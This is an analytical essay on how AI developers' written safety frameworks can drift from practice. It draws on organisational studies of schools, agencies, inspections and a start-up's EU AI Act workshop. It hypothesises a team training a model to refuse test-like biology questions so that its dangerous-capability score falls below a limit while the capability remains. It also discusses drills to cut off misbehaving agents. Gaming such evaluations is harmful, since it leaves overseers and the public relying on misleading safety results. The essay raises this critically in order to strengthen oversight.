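For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years observing an American elementary school that he called Costen. Officially, teachers were accountable for what their pupils learned, but in practice they ran their classrooms largely as they saw fit. Then the school hired a principal who set out to enforce this accountability. She visited classrooms, looked through grade books and pupils' work, and pressed teachers to adopt uniform methods.

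Teachers called the result "turmoil". They no longer knew what counted as good teaching or what the principal would expect next, and came to oppose her openly. They also began to remember the past as more orderly than it probably was. The policy felt new when it was applied because it had caused little trouble while it was ignored.

Hallett explains the conflict better than he measures its benefits, and his study doesn't establish whether the children learned more. But it suggests a complication for anyone who surveys staff at an AI developer. If a new head of safety starts refusing launches at a review gate that had been a formality, engineers' opinion of the safety programme might well fall just as it begins to work. An assessor who sees that fall should find out what engineers are complaining about, since a delayed launch is a very different grievance from a form that nobody reads.

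András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a slower route, at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal method for dividing up its budget, but its senior officials objected to the method on ideological grounds and kept allocating money by their own judgement. To look compliant, they brought in younger people trained to do the calculations. The newcomers believed in the method, and as they gained influence and older officials left, the agency began to budget the way its documents described.

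An AI developer could likewise hire evaluation specialists mainly to satisfy regulators and end up with people who want the framework to work. They would need to stay long enough to gain influence, which frequent reorganisations made difficult for the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. Recoupling also took years at the agency, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. Hallett and Tilcsik each studied one organisation where recoupling happened, so their studies don't show how often dormant policies stay dormant.

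Recoupling can also last only as long as the inspection. In *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, Duncan and Everitt (2022) studied principals who had to evaluate teachers under a state mandate. To spare teachers stress, principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show", a lesson that followed district policy but differed from their everyday teaching. Duncan and Everitt consider this a new form of ceremonial conformity. An evaluator who watched such a lesson would see real compliance but learn little about the next day's class. Continuous access or unpredictable visits would make this much harder to sustain.

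### Can a promise pull practice along?

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), the communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that it can be useful for companies to announce social or environmental ideals they don't yet meet. Employees can cite the announcement when they ask for money or time, critics can quote it to managers, and managers may be embarrassed enough by the inconsistency to act. If companies could announce only what they already did, they would lose this pressure.

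Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) described something similar among banks that had signed the Equator Principles, a set of social and environmental standards for financing large projects. They argued that the banks' public talk gradually committed them to more than they had intended, a process they called "creeping commitment". Their evidence is mostly stories from people in and around the banks, which is weaker than a record of loans the banks refused.

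The obvious objection is that a company gets credit for a promise when it makes it and can then keep postponing delivery. Christensen et al. accept that talk can replace action. Westphal and Zajac's research on executive pay suggests the same, since boards that adopted incentive plans for show became less likely to make more substantial reforms.

Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators at OpenAI fits both views so far. Critics used it as a standard to judge the November programme, but the evaluators still don't have that access. OpenAI plans to broaden access in early 2027, which could be either progress or postponement. It would be easier to tell which if the promise had a date and a named owner.

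Legal enforcement under laws such as California's SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer could separate binding commitments from goals with target dates in its framework, but readers would then have to watch whether any of the goals ever became commitments.

### Working through the law with developers

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tested a more direct method at a start-up that makes AI software for industrial workplaces. About ten people worked there in development and related roles. The company already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, yet knowledge of AI governance was mainly confined to Jarvers, its AI governance officer, and to documents that colleagues rarely opened.

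The start-up's products don't count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case that changed. Jarvers condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements, such as keeping logs and managing risks, and adjusted the list with the chief technology officer. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner met for 90 minutes. In three groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement, what the product needed, and what they could do about both. They then charted their ideas by impact and effort. The researchers turned the ideas into concrete actions, which became tasks in the tracker the developers used for their other work.

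Developers reacted to the requirements in three ways. Some requirements matched work they already wanted to do, some described what the product did already, and some looked like paperwork. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed one of each for eight weeks:

| Requirement | Developers' view | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of what the AI does | Useful for tracing faults that customers report | Two developers installed a logging tool, in about 32 hours of work |
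| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | The product already did it | A two-hour check and a written record, with no change to the product |
| Technical documentation | "Negligible" value beyond compliance | The governance officer interviewed three developers and drew up diagrams with them, in about eight hours |

Even the popular task was nearly dropped to meet a deadline. The installation ran into trouble on its first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a delivery to a customer was due. The finished logs also fall short of what the Act requires of certain high-risk systems, because they record which customer organisation used the AI but not which person checked its output.

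Developers rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact. They said they already looked for risks when they debugged and reviewed code, and they thought the formal process served auditors. They were puzzled by the data governance requirement because they used other companies' models and did no training of their own. The problem was also partly legal, because the European Commission still hadn't published the simplified documentation template it was required to provide for small companies. A team that wrote everything up before then might have to do it again.

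Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a requirement seriously when they can see that it helps users or themselves, and treat it as box-ticking when it seems to help only auditors. This is worrying for frontier AI, because engineers may find it easiest to dismiss the requirements that matter most to the public. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons does little for most customers, and a risk report exists largely so that outsiders can check the company.

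One participant said afterwards that governance seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources. The surveys asked for people's names, and the colleague responsible for governance would read the answers, which may have encouraged politeness. The study covered one small team and had no comparison group, so it can't separate the workshop's effect from that of a persistent governance officer. But it does follow a few legal requirements through to finished engineering work, which very few studies of AI governance have done.

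A large company may try to connect policy with daily work through software. At the telecommunications company that Thuis and Levina studied, staff often bypassed the official AI development platform for simpler "shadow tools". Workshops, regular meetings to review models, and standards that staff applied to themselves did help to make the connection.

Shadow tools make an assessor's job harder, because the official platform's records would be incomplete even if staff were governing their models carefully elsewhere. They are also a reason to watch engineers work before building a gate into their software, because if the approved route takes an hour and a spreadsheet takes five minutes, many people will use the spreadsheet.

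### What random inspections did to injuries

Neither the workshop nor the review meetings provide evidence that anyone became safer. The best evidence of improved safety comes from ordinary workplaces in California, where the state's safety agency chose some inspections in high-hazard industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces the agency inspected with 409 similar ones it could have picked but didn't.

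Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no detectable loss of jobs or sales, and inspected companies were no more likely to go out of business. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own logs, which was sensible because an inspection can make an employer keep better logs and so appear more dangerous.

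A later study by the same three researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), examined a federal programme that also chose some inspections at random. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the following five years, a reduction of about 9 percent. Similar results from two separate programmes make it much less likely that the first result was due to chance.

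These findings count against the most pessimistic reading of Meyer and Rowan, in which organisations turn every inspection into a ritual. Employers did something that prevented injuries, rather than just tidying their records. The studies can't show which part of the inspection mattered. It may have been the fine, the order to fix a particular machine, or the advice.

Unlike the outsiders whom AI developers hire, government inspectors have a legal right to enter, can impose penalties, and take no pay from the employer. They also look for hazards that everyone understands, such as a saw without a guard, whereas an AI inspector would often have to judge hazards that specialists still dispute. AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to repeat the study by counting them. Researchers could instead count something more frequent, such as how often internal agents hold permissions they shouldn't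 have, and assign inspections at random across teams or companies.

### When following the rules more closely doesn't help

All of this supports making practice match the documents. But a close match can leave risk unchanged, and critics of tighter rules think it can sometimes increase risk.

#### The wrong rule, followed well

A developer can run every required test on time and learn little if the tests are poor. Staff at Anthropic filled in a survey about how they used Claude Opus 4.6, but METR found the questions too coarse to support the company's conclusion. This is an example of means–ends decoupling. Enforcing the original survey more strictly would not have helped.

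Frank Wijen, a management scholar, argued in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014) that sustainability standards face a trade-off when causes are hard to trace and practices are hard to observe. Precise rules and strong incentives get more companies to comply, but they also stop people from adapting when a rule doesn't suit local conditions. His remedies include helping people adopt the goal as their own, so that they can use judgement. Companies can also use that judgement to avoid inconvenient rules.

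A developer can soften this trade-off by keeping a requirement fixed while letting the method for meeting it change. For example, its framework could require an up-to-date test for biological risk before every release, with outside experts reviewing the test every few months. An engineer who thought the test was out of date could propose a replacement but couldn't skip the existing test in the meantime. This works only for risks that somebody knows how to test for.

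#### Measures that become targets

People who must meet a numerical target tend to focus on whatever raises the number. Diamond and Spillane, in *High-Stakes Accountability in Urban Elementary Schools*, compared two high-performing schools with two on probation for poor results. The schools on probation focused on complying, and concentrated their effort on certain pupils, subjects and benchmark grades. An inspector could fairly have called the policy integrated, because it had changed what happened in classrooms, but it hadn't changed things for everyone it was meant to help. With only four schools, the study can't separate the effect of probation from other differences between them.

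An AI team could do the same with a dangerous-capability test. Suppose a model scores 22 percent on a biology test with a limit of 20. The team trains it to refuse the kinds of questions on the test, and the score drops to 17. Someone who asked for the same help in different words might get it as easily as before.

Keeping some of the questions secret from the training team would help, as would having outsiders write new ones for each model. In Gujarat, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy, regardless of whether the factory was clean or dirty. A developer could likewise reward its evaluators for results that an outsider can reproduce, regardless of whether those results let the model through.

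#### Safety clutter

Organisations can also accumulate procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make operations safer. Drew Rae, David Provan and two colleagues call this clutter in *Safety Clutter* (2018). It arises when organisations duplicate a check, apply it to work it doesn't suit, or specify it in more detail than the risk warrants. It persists because adding a rule after an accident looks responsible, and a manager who removes one will be blamed if something goes wrong. Rae and colleagues worry that people who see a lot of pointless safety work will stop taking the useful work seriously.

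Frontier developers could easily accumulate clutter because California, New York, Illinois, the EU code and the White House accord call for overlapping documents, and a company might assign each one to a different team. The start-up's logging tool is an example of a better approach because it helped with both legal compliance and the developers' own debugging. A frontier developer could list every requirement that calls for the same test, run the test once and reuse the result.

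Deciding what to remove is harder, because a check that has never found anything may be clutter or may guard against something rare. Counting how often each commitment changes a decision can't settle this by itself. The team can test the check by planting a fault that it ought to catch. If it misses the fault, there is a good case for repairing or dropping the check.

#### Governance inversion

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) goes further and suggests that more regulation may leave an organisation with less control over its AI. In ordinary decoupling the documents have little effect on the work, but in Frimpong's account they damage it. Legal, compliance, ethics and security departments each acquire a share of the authority, so no one clearly has the power to act. The organisation adds committees that cannot veto anything. Outside vendors gain control, although the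 organisation remains accountable for the results. When something goes wrong, layers of approval slow the response.

Parts of Frimpong's theory resemble what happened in earlier cases. The regulator learned of the change to Boeing's MCAS software in fragments, and the ethics staff, product managers and executives in the AI interviews tended to think that somebody else could stop a launch. But Frimpong's paper offers no data, only six propositions for other researchers to test. One proposition is also close to circular, because it predicts inversion where an organisation has plenty of formal governance and little concentrated authority, then lists much the same features as signs of inversion.

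The hypothesis applies more clearly to banks and hospitals that buy AI than to the companies that build it. A frontier developer controls its own models, though it can still depend on outsiders for important work, as Anthropic did when Irregular built its test environments. The randomised inspections show that outside regulation doesn't generally weaken safety, but they don't refute Frimpong's argument, which is mainly about committees and reporting duties in organisations with complex AI.

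A developer could test the claim about slow responses fairly easily by running surprise drills that measure how long staff take to cut off a misbehaving agent's access, then repeating them after adding a new committee or approval step. If staff took longer, the developer would have a reason to simplify. Frimpong recommends giving named people clear ownership, technical access and the power to pause a deployment. This advice is compatible with integration and quite close to what Charnock and colleagues want for evaluators' findings.

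### Which conditions have more than one kind of evidence?

Only one of the conditions that seem to bring documents and practice together has experimental evidence. The evidence for the others comes from statistical comparisons, interviews and field studies.

| Condition | Randomised evidence | Statistical comparisons | Interviews and field studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside checker whom the company doesn't choose, with consequences for bad results | Workplace inspections; Gujarat's factory audits | American factories under the Clean Air Act; Chinese firms with demanding customers | Little |
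| Powerful insiders who want the policy to work | None | Executive pay and share buy-backs; safety-climate research | Hallett's school; Tilcsik's agency; AI ethics staff |
| Procedures that fit engineers' own idea of good work | None | None | Sandholtz's engineering groups; the start-up's workshop; partly the telecommunications company |
| Rules built into engineers' software | None | None | Mixed: useful in some interviews, often bypassed at the telecommunications company |

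The case is strongest for independent checks with consequences, partly because the experiments measured harm as well as compliance. But the experiments covered factories and other physical workplaces, and the improvements were moderate.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that support from powerful insiders helps, but no experiment has tested this. Companies with committed managers may also be better run in other ways, and a manager can be committed to the wrong policy. The evidence for the third condition is consistent across different settings, but it all comes from small qualitative studies. A large developer could test this condition fairly easily by randomly choosing which teams work through the safety framework together and which simply receive it, then comparing how many of the framework's commitments become finished tasks in each group.
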